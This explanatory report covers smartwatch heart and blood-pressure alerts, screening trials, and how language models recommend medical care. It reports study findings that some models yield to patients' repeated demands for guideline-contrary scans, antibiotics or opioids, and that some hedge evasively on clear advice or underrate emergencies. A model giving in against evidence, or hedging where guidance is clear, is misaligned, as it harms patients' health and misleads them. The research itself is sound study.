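Personal baselines could spare healthy people with unusual readings from repeated false alerts, yet give more people at least one. A healthy person whose resting heart rate has always been 88 would no longer get an alarm every month. But if the agent flags any reading outside the range where that person's readings fall 99% of the time, it will wrongly flag each healthy user in 1% of checks. A population cut-off set to flag 1% of readings would mostly flag the same few people repeatedly, because resting heart rate differs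 more between people than it does from month to month in one person.

Personal baselines can also hide disease. If the agent compares today's heart rate with the average of the past three months, and the rate climbs by one beat per minute each month, the difference never exceeds about two beats per minute, even after the rate has risen by twelve in a year. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes outdated as the person ages, gets fitter or starts a new medicine. If someone already had high blood pressure when they bought the watch, their baseline will be high too, so comparing new readings with it can miss the condition.

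### What watches find and miss

Researchers have studied watches more for atrial fibrillation than for any other condition. In the Apple Heart Study, the watch checked the wearer's pulse for one minute every two hours. If the pulse looked irregular, the watch checked every 15 minutes, and it notified the wearer when five out of six readings were irregular.

The study enrolled 419,297 people with no known AF. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that the watch notified 2,161 of them, or 0.52%, over a median of 117 days. The researchers offered those people an ECG patch to wear for up to a week, and 450 returned one with usable data. The patch found AF in 34% of those 450. The study also reported a positive predictive value of 84%, but that figure covers only how often an ECG showed AF at the moment of a notification.

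The 34% probably understates how often the notifications were right. The international expert statement *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (2021) points out that AF often comes and goes. A person's heart may therefore have been back in normal rhythm by the time the patch arrived. The 84% is probably too high, because researchers could calculate it only for people who had another notification while wearing the patch, and those people were more likely to have frequent AF. The true figure for a first notification should lie between the two.

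Even if two-thirds of the notifications were false, the confirmation rule kept false notifications to roughly one per 400,000 samples, given that a watch sampling every two hours takes about 1,400 samples in 117 days. The Japanese monitor had no such rule, so a single odd recording was enough to trigger an alert. Its users were older and had high blood pressure, but even among Apple study participants aged 65 and over, the watch notified only about 3%.

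Apple's rule achieves this by ignoring short episodes. In *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025) calculate that a single unbroken episode must last about an hour and a quarter to trigger a notification. The watch also stops sampling when the wearer moves too much or the strap is loose. Fitbit's software monitors more continuously but requires at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*.

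None of the large studies measured how many cases the watches missed among all their participants. In the Fitbit Heart Study, the device gave a notification during AF in 67.6% of the people whose patches detected it. Those people had already had one notification, so their AF was of a kind the device can detect, and its sensitivity among all wearers is probably lower. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) reports the same weakness in two watches tested on people who had recently had a stroke. The watches could find AF, but how well depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long people wore the device. Johnson and colleagues conclude that nobody should use a watch to rule out AF.

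They also estimate that giving every notified wearer in the world a week of ECG monitoring would produce 31 million days of recordings, assuming 560 million users and a notification rate of 0.8%. Software could read them without a technician. In one trial, an AI model was 14 times less likely than technicians to miss a serious rhythm problem, but it raised 12 false positives per 1,000 days, compared with the technicians' 5. Over a week, about 8% of people would get a false positive from the AI, compared with 3% from technicians, so repeated testing causes false alarms in the confirmation step too.

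### Why a brief episode may matter less

Doctors treat AF mainly to prevent strokes. When the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, blood can pool and clot, and a clot can travel to the brain. Anticoagulants make clots less likely but can cause serious bleeding, so doctors reserve them for people at high enough risk of stroke. They estimate that risk with the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which gives points for age, female sex, heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease and previous strokes. According to EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*, doctors typically recommend anticoagulants when the estimated risk reaches 2% a year, which corresponds to a score of at least 2 for men or 3 for women.

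Researchers developed this rule largely from patients whose AF doctors had found through symptoms or an ordinary ECG. An ordinary ECG lasts about ten seconds. If someone has AF for one hour a month, a randomly timed ECG has about a 1 in 720 chance of detecting it, while someone who is always in AF will test positive every time. These patients therefore tended to have a lot of AF. A device that monitors all day also detects AF in people who have very little of it, and the same score may overstate their risk.

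Studies of pacemakers and other implanted devices, which record every episode of atrial fibrillation, suggest that the risk of stroke depends on how long the episodes last. In the ASSERT study, the risk was clearly higher only in people who had an episode longer than 24 hours. The ARTESiA trial then compared the anticoagulant apixaban with aspirin in 4,012 people whose devices had recorded episodes lasting between six minutes and 24 hours. Their average score on CHA2DS2-VASc, a scale used to estimate stroke risk, was nearly 4. Yet only about 1.2% of those on aspirin had a stroke or a clot blocking another artery each year, less than the 2% at which doctors usually start treatment.

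Treatment still helped some of them. Apixaban cut the rate of strokes and clots to about 0.8% a year but raised major bleeding from 0.9% to 1.7%. People with scores above 4 had a risk of about 2.2% a year on aspirin and benefited most, while those below 4 gained almost nothing. Brief AF can therefore harm some people, and Johnson and colleagues worry that watches will miss short episodes in the high-risk people for whom they matter.

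Most wearers are not like that. In the Apple study, the average participant was 41, and the people found to have AF had an average age of 59. Johnson and colleagues note that many of them would have too low a stroke risk to benefit from anticoagulants. For a healthy 45-year-old like the runner, a correct AF notification might lead to years of cardiology appointments with no change in treatment. She might still benefit from losing weight, drinking less or treating the rhythm itself early, but no prospective study has yet shown that acting on AF found by a wearable improves health.

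### Does looking for AF prevent strokes?

Two large Scandinavian trials tested this with devices other than watches. In the Danish LOOP trial, published in 2021, doctors implanted a small heart monitor under the skin of 1,501 people aged 70 to 90 who had at least one other risk factor for stroke. Another 4,503 people had usual care. Over about five years, doctors diagnosed AF in 32% of the monitored group and 12% of the others, and more than twice as many monitored people took anticoagulants. Strokes and similar clots occurred in 4.5% of the monitored group and 5.6% of the others, a result consistent with monitoring reducing these events by up to 39% or increasing them by up to 5%. Major bleeding occurred in 4.3% of the monitored group and 3.5% of the others, a difference that could also be due to chance.

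The Swedish STROKESTOP trial invited about 14,000 people aged 75 or 76 to record a short ECG twice a day for two weeks, and compared them with a similar number who were not invited. After about seven years, 31.9% of the invited group and 33.0% of the uninvited group had suffered a stroke, another clot or a serious bleed, or had died. The difference, about 11 people per 1,000, only just reached statistical significance. Only half of those invited took part, so the effect on participants may have been larger.

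Occasional checks may work better than continuous ones because they find mostly the heavier, more dangerous AF, but the difference between the STROKESTOP and LOOP results could also come from the trials' size and design. STROKESTOP was nearly five times as large as LOOP and counted many more kinds of event, so it could detect a much smaller effect. LOOP may have been too small to confirm a real reduction in strokes.

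In 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that grades preventive care, gave an I grade, for insufficient evidence, to screening for atrial fibrillation (AF) in people aged 50 and over without symptoms. The panel could not tell whether the benefits outweigh the harms, so it recommended neither for nor against screening. Michiel Winter, a cardiologist quoted in TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, says European guidelines go further and recommend screening everyone aged 75 or over, and people from 65 who have another risk factor. Winter adds that the guidelines don't explain how to screen, so in practice doctors don't do it.

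Winter's own trial, EQUAL, tested a watch on the people most likely to benefit. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) reports on 437 Dutch patients aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke. Half wore an Apple Watch for six months and recorded an ECG when they had symptoms or received a notification. Doctors found new AF in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the patients who had standard care, which is one extra diagnosis for every 14 people monitored. TCTMD reports that 57% of the episodes found in the watch group caused no symptoms, and that all the patients diagnosed with AF started anticoagulants.

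Even among these high-risk patients, false alarms were common. Of 37 people with at least one watch ECG initially labelled as AF, 20 had the condition. The trial was far too small to show whether treatment helped. Each group had two major cardiovascular events, and the only stroke was in the watch group.

*The Heartline Experience* (2025) describes a trial that enrolled 34,244 Americans aged 65 or over and assigned three-quarters of them to a watch and an app that encouraged them to follow up notifications. After two years, 86% of participants still used the app at least weekly, helped by a points-based reward scheme. The investigators scheduled the results for a cardiology meeting in March 2026. The main outcome was the time until a doctor confirmed AF, so success on that measure would not by itself show that watches prevent strokes. In September, UCSF's *Can AI Boost A-Fib Detection and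 Diagnose Over Standard Monitoring?* (2026) announced a newer trial that also aims to speed up diagnosis, using a home blood pressure monitor that detects AF.

### Smartwatch blood pressure notices

High blood pressure is a more promising target because it is common and people can confirm it at home. According to AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, Apple's hypertension feature uses machine learning instead of a cuff, looking for signs of hypertension in 30 days of data from the watch's light sensor. If it finds any, it suggests that the wearer measure their blood pressure at home for a week and then talk to a doctor.

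In a validation study of more than 2,000 people, the feature had a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3% for blood pressure of 130/80 or higher. It misses more than half of people with hypertension and flags about one in 13 people without it. In a 2026 research letter in JAMA, Jordana Cohen and colleagues combined these figures with national survey data to estimate what a notice means for American adults with no known blood pressure problem. ConsultantLive gives their results by age. The percentages in this table come from the letter, and the numbers of people are calculated from the sensitivity, specificity and prevalence.

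| Out of 1,000 people | Under 30 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Have hypertension | 140 | 450 |
| Get a notice and have hypertension | 58 | 185 |
| Get a notice but don't have it | 66 | 42 |
| Get no notice but have it | 82 | 265 |
| Chance of hypertension after a notice | 47% | 81% |
| Chance of hypertension without a notice | about 10% | 34% |

For someone under 30, a notice is about as likely to be wrong as right. For someone over 60, a notice is usually right, but a third of people that age who don't get one also have hypertension. The feature is better for prompting a blood pressure check than for replacing one, because an older person who is reassured by the lack of a notice and skips a check could be worse off than someone without a watch.

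The figures also don't cover how false notices accumulate over many months. If the specificity of 92.3% applies to each 30-day period and errors are independent, 62% of people with normal blood pressure would get at least one false notice within a year. Errors probably recur in the same people, because the same wrist and blood vessels produce the signal each time, so the real share should be lower. If errors always recurred in the same people, it would be about 8%. Finding out how many healthy users the feature will eventually alarm requires a study that follows them for a year or more.

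Cohen told MedTech Dive that people who get a notice are meaningfully more likely to have hypertension. An agent could improve on the notice by taking age into account and by reminding older people who don't get one that they still need an ordinary blood pressure check.

### Worry and visits to the doctor

There is less evidence on how alerts affect the people who receive them. In *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, researchers gave Apple Watches to 6,765 adult patients and asked them to report any irregular heart rate notification. Of the 76 people the researchers then assessed, 32 (42%) said the notification had made them anxious, though the questionnaire doesn't show how long the anxiety lasted. Among 59 who sent in an ECG from the watch, 52 had a normal rhythm at that moment. That doesn't prove the notifications were wrong, since the AF may have stopped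 before the ECG.

In 2020, Wyatt and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published a review of the records of 264 patients who had sought care over a possible abnormal pulse on an Apple Watch. Doctors gave 60% of them a standard ECG, 29% a portable heart monitor and 24% a chest X-ray, the test that set off the Denver patient's cascade. Only 30 patients (11%) received a heart diagnosis that doctors could act on. Just 41 patients had an alert explicitly noted in their records, and 58 had already been diagnosed with AF, so many visits may have come from people checking their own pulse readings.

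The EQUAL trial was more encouraging. In the watch group, 5.9% of participants visited an emergency department, compared with 8.3% of the control group. The difference could be chance, but there was no sign that the watches led to more emergency visits. However, participants had unusual support, with trained nurses who reviewed each ECG within 24 hours and phoned patients if a cardiologist confirmed a problem.

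Without such support, many people do nothing. In the Japanese study, only 23.5% of those who received a "possible AF" alert went to a doctor because of it within three months. Not going may have been sensible, given that 87% of them did not have confirmed AF. Participants with alerts on two consecutive days had about twice the odds of seeking care, so some seem to have waited for a second alert before acting.

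But the people who did not see a doctor included many who needed treatment. Nearly half of those with confirmed AF still had no diagnosis from their own doctors after 12 months, partly because the study did not tell participants what the cardiologists had found. People who felt no palpitations on the day of the alert had half the odds of seeing a doctor. They were judging the alert by how they felt, but AF often causes no symptoms, which is why people are screened for it.

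### The case for monitoring

The first sign of AF is sometimes a stroke, and the first sign of high blood pressure is sometimes a heart attack. In a University of Utah article (2026), Adam Bress, senior author on the JAMA letter, calls high blood pressure a "silent killer" and the leading modifiable cause of heart disease. Drugs for it are cheap and well tested. Continuous monitoring suits conditions like this, which cause no symptoms for years and can be confirmed without a scan or a biopsy.

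Older people at high risk have the most to gain from watches. T. Jared Bunch, a cardiologist on Heartline's executive committee, told TCTMD that the watches are "extremely valuable tools" for people over 65 with risk factors such as high blood pressure or diabetes. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that people aged 65 to 74 may benefit more than those over 74, because they are less likely to bleed on anticoagulants, have more years to lose to disability after a stroke, and may see doctors less often.

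GAO notes that remote monitoring could help underserved people and that more information could let doctors diagnose patients sooner. A watch could check the pulse of someone who lives hours from a clinic. But so far the people who buy watches have mostly been young, with an average age of 41 in the Apple study and 35 in a similar study of Huawei devices. To reach those at highest risk, health services will probably have to supply the watches, as EQUAL did, and pay somebody to read the results. In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told Congress that he wanted every American to wear such a device within four years. That would reach many isolated people who could benefit, but also far more healthy young people, for whom an alert is more likely to be false.

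Johnson and colleagues suggest a way to separate the two groups. If the watch detected an irregular pulse, it could ask the wearer to record an ECG, and software would forward the ECG to a doctor only if it showed a rhythm problem. People at high risk of stroke or heart failure could have longer monitoring, with AI reading the recordings. The ECG check would spare many healthy wearers a doctor's visit, but it would miss any episode that ended before the recording began.

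## Do today's AI models recommend too much care?

How much medical care a proactive agent leads to depends partly on what its language model tends to recommend. Recent models rarely recommend tests that doctors widely agree are useless. They do worse where the evidence is unclear, and in one comparison their recommendations cost about three times as much as physicians' did. They also sometimes recommend too little care, even in emergencies. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models answering questions, often about people who are already ill.

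### Agreement with screening guidelines

The broadest test is *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026). It compared answers from 35 Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI models with all 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF). Twenty-eight models took part in 2025 and ten in 2026, including three that took part in both years. For each recommendation, a model wrote a question from someone the recommendation applies to, such as a 70-year-old man who has smoked and asks about screening for an aneurysm in the body's main artery. Another model then judged whether each answer matched the official advice.

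The best 2025 model agreed with the task force in 67% of cases, and the best 2026 model agreed in 88%. Across all models, agreement varied widely depending on the grade the task force gave.

| USPSTF grade | Meaning | Recommendations | Agreement in 2025 | Agreement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recommended, substantial benefit | 14 | 85% | 93% |
| B | Recommended, at least moderate benefit | 40 | 73% | 84% |
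| C | Offer selectively, small benefit | 8 | 92% | 95% |
| D | Advises against | 22 | 62% | 83% |
| I | Not enough evidence to judge | 58 | 28% | 41% |

Results for the three models tested in both years barely changed, so the improvement comes from newer models replacing older ones. Most of the weaker models were also missing from the 2026 group, which makes the pooled improvement look larger than it would in a like-for-like comparison.

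For a proactive agent, the last row matters most. It covers 58 of the 142 recommendations and, at the 2026 rates, accounts for about three-quarters of all disagreements. Screening for atrial fibrillation, which watches already do, belongs in this row. Screening based on new patterns that an agent finds in sensor data will often belong there too, because researchers have seldom tested whether acting on a new signal helps anyone.

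The right answer about these services is that nobody knows whether they do more good than harm. The models seldom gave a wrong answer by pushing a test outright. In an automated sorting of the 2026 answers, 85% hedged or encouraged the user to look for more information or consult someone. Such an answer does little harm to someone already wondering about the test. But an agent that raises the subject itself and says the same thing is referring a healthy person for a service the task force has declined to recommend.

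The 41% may be too low, because the judging model could have counted some reasonable hedging as disagreement. It judged every answer twice and was highly consistent, but it could have made the same mistake both times.

The models did much better when they had to give a definite answer. The two best models of 2026 matched the official grade in 94% of cases when asked for a letter grade instead of advice, although they still made the most errors on I grades. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the best agreement on advice to 96%. In the standard test, the user also promised to treat the advice as hypothetical and non-binding, and removing that promise cut the share of hedged answers from 85% to 51%. Developers write an agent's instructions, so they largely decide how plainly it passes on official advice.

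All the simulated users belonged to the group that the recommendation covers, so the results can't show whether a model would suggest a lung scan to someone outside that group, such as the 45-year-old runner if she has never smoked. An agent that monitors healthy people would often encounter such cases.

### Tests that doctors advise against

Choosing Wisely, a campaign that began in the United States in 2012, collects advice from medical societies on tests and treatments to avoid. In a study published in the Annals of Internal Medicine in October 2026, researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Clalit, an Israeli health provider, turned 15 of its recommendations into 225 short cases and gave them to six commercial models. Some of the patients needed nothing, while others had extra details that justified a test or treatment, so a model couldn't do well by refusing everything. The Hebrew-language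 article *Language models only rarely recommend unnecessary tests* (Blizovsky, 2026) reports that the models recommended unnecessary tests in 5.4% of cases.

The models erred mainly where medical experts disagree, as Swan (2026) also reports in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*. Yesil (2026), in *AI Models Curb Low-Value Care Lapses*, seems to describe the same study and names the main lapse as thyroid ultrasound, the scan behind South Korea's surge in thyroid surgery. Although an error rate of 5% is low, an agent that repeats this error among millions of users could do considerable harm.

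A second study from the same month looks much worse for the models. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026), the tests and referrals that language models recommended across 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (TechTarget, 2026) attributes the higher cost to the AI tools suggesting more care.

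The two results are compatible. A Choosing Wisely case covers care that a medical society has already advised against. A plan for a whole patient involves many more choices, so a model can reject every test on a list of known bad ones and still recommend a dozen others that are each defensible. Listing one more test also takes a model little extra computation, whereas a doctor can wait for the first result before ordering the second.

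Cost is a rough measure of excess, though, because one scan can cost more than many blood tests, and some of the additional care might have found something the physicians missed. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) compares the models with treating physicians, who could examine the patient and may have ruled out possibilities that a written case leaves open.

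A better way to identify unnecessary care is to ask several doctors what each patient needs. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sense and Sensitivity*, with cases that included patients' Reddit posts, summaries of cancer patients and exam questions about skin disease. For each case, three doctors judged whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. Most of the five models tested recommended unnecessary care more often than individual doctors did.

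How patients described their symptoms also affected the models' accuracy. The researchers rewrote some cases in a more emotional or colloquial tone, or with anxious and hesitant wording, while trying to keep the medical facts the same. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was initially 91.7% accurate, slightly above the doctors' 90.5%, but lost ten percentage points when the tone became more colourful. Two of the models lost an average of 13 and 14 points across all the rewrites, even on cases where the doctors' majority view had not changed.

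By late 2026 all five models were outdated, and four were fairly small models that anyone could download. The standard also favoured the doctors somewhat, because other doctors had set it. Still, the sensitivity to tone is relevant to agents, because one part of an agent may write the description that another part acts on. If the software that analyses the runner's data describes her heart rate as "worrying" instead of "six beats higher," the model that chooses the next step may be more likely to recommend a scan, though nobody seems to have tested this.

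### When the patient insists

Some patients keep asking for a test after a doctor has refused. Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, and training them on people's ratings of their answers may make it worse.

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in the role of an emergency doctor. Another model played a patient who wanted something guidelines advise against and never accepted a refusal. The patient wanted a CT scan for a typical migraine, antibiotics for a sinus infection that was probably viral, or opioids for a back injury from lifting something. The instructions for each doctor model included the relevant guideline, so refusing required no medical knowledge. There were 1,425 conversations, each ten exchanges long.

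| Model | Agreed to CT scan | Agreed to antibiotics | Agreed to opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 models | 44% | 38% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 60% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 32% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A panel of three models judged whether the doctor had given in. Two physicians checked 95 of the conversations and almost always agreed with the panel. The patient's tactics made little difference. Fear, stories about friends, stubbornness, presumption and supposed studies each worked 35% to 39% of the time.

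Peng and colleagues suspect that models resist requests for opioids more because addiction and overdose are vivid harms that are common in their training text. The harms of an unneeded scan, such as an incidental finding that leads to a biopsy, are less certain and come later. If that is right, models are worst at guarding against the kind of harm that screening causes. But the study used only three scenarios, so the difference could have another cause, such as how each case was written.

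The models date from October 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. These may not resist better, since Peng and colleagues found no consistent improvement in newer models. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini refused every time, so a model can resist consistently. The Choosing Wisely study did not test patients who insist. Dean Ariel, a family doctor and one of the study's researchers, says in the Hebrew-language article *Asking the chat whether to get tested?* (Gueta, 2026) that models have become much better at standing firm when they recognise a possible danger, but that users can eventually persuade them.

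Human doctors give in too, as Ganguli's survey showed, and Peng and colleagues did not put doctors through the same ten rounds.

An agent that sends unprompted messages could lead a user to press for a test, then agree to it. Suppose the runner's assistant tells her only that her heart rate has risen and that this is usually harmless. She remembers her parent's lung cancer, and by the next evening she is asking for a chest scan. A model that would never have suggested the scan may agree to it on the fourth request, and the conversation log would show that the user asked for it.

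### Habits learned from doctors

An agent also has to decide which of several useful things to mention first. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, gave seven models a survey that 137 American physicians had answered in 2017. The survey described two middle-aged smokers with obesity and high blood pressure, and asked which preventive services the physician would discuss in a 40-minute visit, or in a short visit with five minutes for prevention. The models answered as 137 invented physicians with a mix of ages, sexes and experience similar to that of the real ones.

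When at least three-quarters of the physicians would discuss a service, or at most a quarter would, the models made the same choice 94% of the time. When the physicians were more divided, the models matched them only 21% of the time. In the short visits, for example, 38% of the physicians said they would probably or definitely discuss diet, exercise and weight, compared with 8.8% of the models' invented physicians.

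Every service on the list had an A or B grade, so this test could not detect unnecessary care. Several models chose services that would add more years of life, per service, than those the physicians chose. But the models neglected lifestyle advice, which is a bad sign for an agent that looks for problems in healthy people. Telling someone to walk more can't produce a false positive or an overdiagnosed cancer, so it is among the safest advice an agent can volunteer.

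The models' answers also varied much less than the physicians'. Different doctors omit different things, so some patients will still hear about exercise from a doctor who cares about it. If one model advises everybody, all patients may miss the same thing.

These results may not carry over to a current agent. The models were 2025 versions, several of them small, and were instructed to follow the standards of May 2017. An agent on a phone also doesn't have the five-minute limit and could bring up exercise a week later.

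### Recommending too little

Models can also recommend too little care. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 test in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health written descriptions of emergencies, including respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill within days. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in up to 52% of cases. A patient who follows such advice could die at home. OpenAI has changed the service during the year, so the rate may be different now.

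Language models can give worse advice when real people use them. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a trial by Bean and colleagues in which adults received common medical scenarios and had to decide what care to seek. Some, chosen at random, used a language model, and the rest used their usual sources. The model gave accurate advice on its own but was far less accurate when people supplied the information. People left out details or misread the answers, and the model sometimes focused on a single term or responded inconsistently to similar symptoms.

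An agent with access to records and sensors could fill in some details that users forget. But years of records contain many more terms that a model could give too much weight.

Some models recommend too much care for some patients and too little for others. In several of the conditions that Gourabathina and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1-32B often recommended care that patients didn't need and also often failed to recommend care that patients did need. A model like this has to get better at telling which patients need care before its developer can usefully make it more or less cautious.

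The models' tendency to give middling advice may explain part of the pattern. Johnson and Gaissmaier found the highest agreement on C-grade recommendations, which leave the decision to the doctor and patient, and they attribute this to the models' general tendency to hedge. Only eight of the 142 recommendations have that grade. "See your doctor soon" suits those eight reasonably well, but it is too slow for someone in respiratory failure and too cautious for a healthy person whose pulse has gradually risen.

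A developer might try to correct the balance by telling the model how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Liu and colleagues tried this with four models and the records of 768 women, some of whom developed diabetes within five years. They varied the stated ratio from a miss being 20 times worse than a false alarm to the reverse, and phrased it in three ways. A model should label more women high-risk as the stated harm of a miss rises relative to that of a false alarm. Only two of the twelve combinations of model and phrasing passed the researchers' tests for this.

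The models had information about risk, since the researchers could use the models' internal activity to separate the women who developed diabetes from the rest about as well as standard statistical methods can. But the models didn't reliably combine that information with what they were told about how bad each kind of error was. When given no ratio between the errors, the smaller Llama model labelled as high-risk 88% of the women who later developed diabetes and 51% of those who stayed healthy. These were small models from 2024, and the strongest current ones may well do better. Still, a developer who writes "avoid unnecessary alarms" in an agent's instructions should check that the sentence changes what the agent recommends.

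### The harm of too much caution

Excessive caution can also lead to deaths. The task force recommends 54 of its 142 services, giving them an A or B grade, but many people never get them. Johnson and Gaissmaier argue that where the official advice is clear, a model trained to present every side may create confusion that the advice was meant to remove. They contrast an evasive answer about breastfeeding support, which has a B grade, with one about syphilis tests in pregnancy that opened with a plain yes and gave the reasons. An answer like the second could protect a baby from a disease that penicillin prevents. Johnson and Gaissmaier also accept that a balanced answer might help people think through a decision.

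A more ambitious version of the argument is that doctors are becoming less capable than AI. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites reports that language models outperform physicians at diagnosis, recommending treatment and choosing cost-effective tests. If those reports are right, a model that sends every user to a doctor is referring them to someone less able, and each restriction on what it may say harms users' health.

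This argument is strong for people with symptoms and for services with an A or B grade, where a firm answer is likely to help. It is much weaker for the 58 services with an I grade. Better reasoning can't make up for missing trial results, and a more persuasive model would only lead more people to get care of unknown value.

### Why diagnostic scores don't measure restraint

The most impressive results in medical AI come from difficult diagnoses. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published in Science that month, in which the company's MAI-DxO system worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests one after another. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency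 cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

This is a large advantage on an important task, but that task differs from monitoring healthy people. A published diagnostic puzzle has an answer, so a system that keeps looking until it finds a disease will do well. Patients in an emergency department may turn out to have nothing serious, but they came because something was wrong. If a set of cases includes few healthy people, a system will rarely lose marks for finding disease in one.

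Two systems that each detect 83% of cases of a disease would get the same score on a test made up only of sick patients, even if one wrongly flags 1% of healthy people and the other 20%. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 have the disease, both would find 83 cases, but the first would also flag 99 healthy people and the second 1,980. Almost half of the people flagged by the first system would have the disease, compared with only 4% of those flagged by the second.

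Medical Economics mentions an AI "diagnostic orchestrator," probably MAI-DxO, that improved accuracy at lower cost. This is evidence of some restraint, and it suggests that letting AI choose tests need not lead to the extra spending seen in the 200-case comparison. But a system that can reach a diagnosis at lower cost may still fail to recognise when a person doesn't need one.

Google has tested a complete health agent, which is closer to the products now on sale than a standalone model is. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports that a study in Nature found the agent did better than Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, on personal health tasks, but that 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. A summary can be unsafe because it leaves out a warning or because it gives a false one. These problems call for opposite corrections, but the 17% figure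 doesn't separate them.

### Questions and initiative

Nearly all these studies gave a model a question or a case and asked for an answer. A person who asks about a headache probably has one, but an agent that starts from a change in sensor data has no reported symptom to go on. It can also choose to send nothing, an option that question-and-answer tests usually lack.

How well a model answers health questions may therefore be a poor guide to how well it decides when to contact a user unprompted. A model might correctly explain, when asked, that the evidence for screening healthy people for atrial fibrillation is insufficient, and still choose to message a healthy user about an irregular pulse. It can answer the question by recalling a guideline, but deciding whether to send the message requires judging whether a particular reading is worth an interruption. Models trained mainly to be helpful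 in conversation have had little training in when not to contact users, though developers could provide it.

Small error rates also add up over repeated reviews. Suppose an agent reviews each user's data once a month and makes an unnecessary recommendation in 5.4% of reviews, the rate from the Choosing Wisely cases. If the errors were independent, about 49% of users who needed nothing would receive at least one unnecessary recommendation within a year. The true share could be much lower, because the researchers built those cases around care that people often receive unnecessarily, and most monthly reviews of a healthy person would be less likely to prompt such recommendations. It could be higher if the agent reviews the data every day.

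## Would an agent's suggestions meet the established criteria for screening?

Public health bodies use published criteria to decide whether to offer a test to people without symptoms. They wrote these criteria for national programmes, but an agent that suggests a test to a healthy person raises much the same question of whether the suggestion is likely to leave that person better off.

### Why an unasked suggestion needs stronger evidence

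In 1971 the British epidemiologists Archie Cochrane and Walter Holland argued that when a patient asks for help, the doctor does what they can and isn't responsible for the gaps in medical knowledge. But a doctor who initiates screening, they argued, should have conclusive evidence that it changes the course of the disease for a significant proportion of the people screened.

The Canadian epidemiologist David Sackett made a similar point more angrily in 2002, calling preventive medicine arrogant because its practitioners pursue people without symptoms, presume that their advice does good and attack anyone who doubts it. He argued that seeking out healthy people amounts to promising that they will be better off on average, and that only randomised trials can support such a promise.

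Sackett was reacting to a trial of hormone therapy, which many doctors had prescribed to healthy women after menopause because they believed it would protect the heart. The trial gave oestrogen and progestin to 8,506 women and a placebo to 8,102. The investigators stopped it after about five years, when the treated group had suffered about 40 more coronary events than the placebo group, and about as many extra strokes and invasive breast cancers. Later analyses suggest a better balance of benefit and harm for women who start treatment near menopause, but doctors had promised older women the same protection.

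One critic replied that doctors also find and treat high blood pressure, diabetes and HIV in people who feel well, and asked whether all of that had been wrong. Sackett's rule allows for these cases if trials support the treatment. Cervical smears are a harder case for the rule because they came into wide use without a randomised trial and probably prevented many deaths. Japan's urine test for neuroblastoma also spread without one, and it led to healthy babies being treated as cancer patients. Both tests had looked sensible beforehand, and requiring a trial first would have protected those babies but delayed the use of smears.

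A developer could object that an agent doesn't approach strangers, since its users chose to install it. This is partly right, because someone who pays for a health coach has asked for some kind of attention and might be furious to learn that the software had detected a dangerous pattern and sent no message. But the 45-year-old runner who linked her watch and records to an assistant hadn't asked about her lungs. The assistant raised the subject.

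In *Primum Non Nocere and the Quality of Evidence*, Ewart argues that avoiding harm should take priority over doing good in screening, because doctors initiate it and most of its harms fall on healthy people. Installing an app weakens only the point about who initiates the screening. If the scan leads to an unnecessary biopsy, the runner's risk of a collapsed lung is the same whether or not she turned on notifications. Her permission bears on whether the agent may look at her data, but it isn't evidence that looking will help her.

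### What the criteria require

The best-known list comes from Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a report for the World Health Organization. James Wilson was a medical officer at the British health ministry, and Gunnar Jungner ran a hospital chemistry department in Sweden. They set out ten criteria:

1. The disease is an important health problem.
2. Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
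3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
4. The disease has an early stage that doctors can recognise.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. People find the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the disease develops.
8. Doctors agree on whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding and treating cases is reasonable compared with other medical spending.
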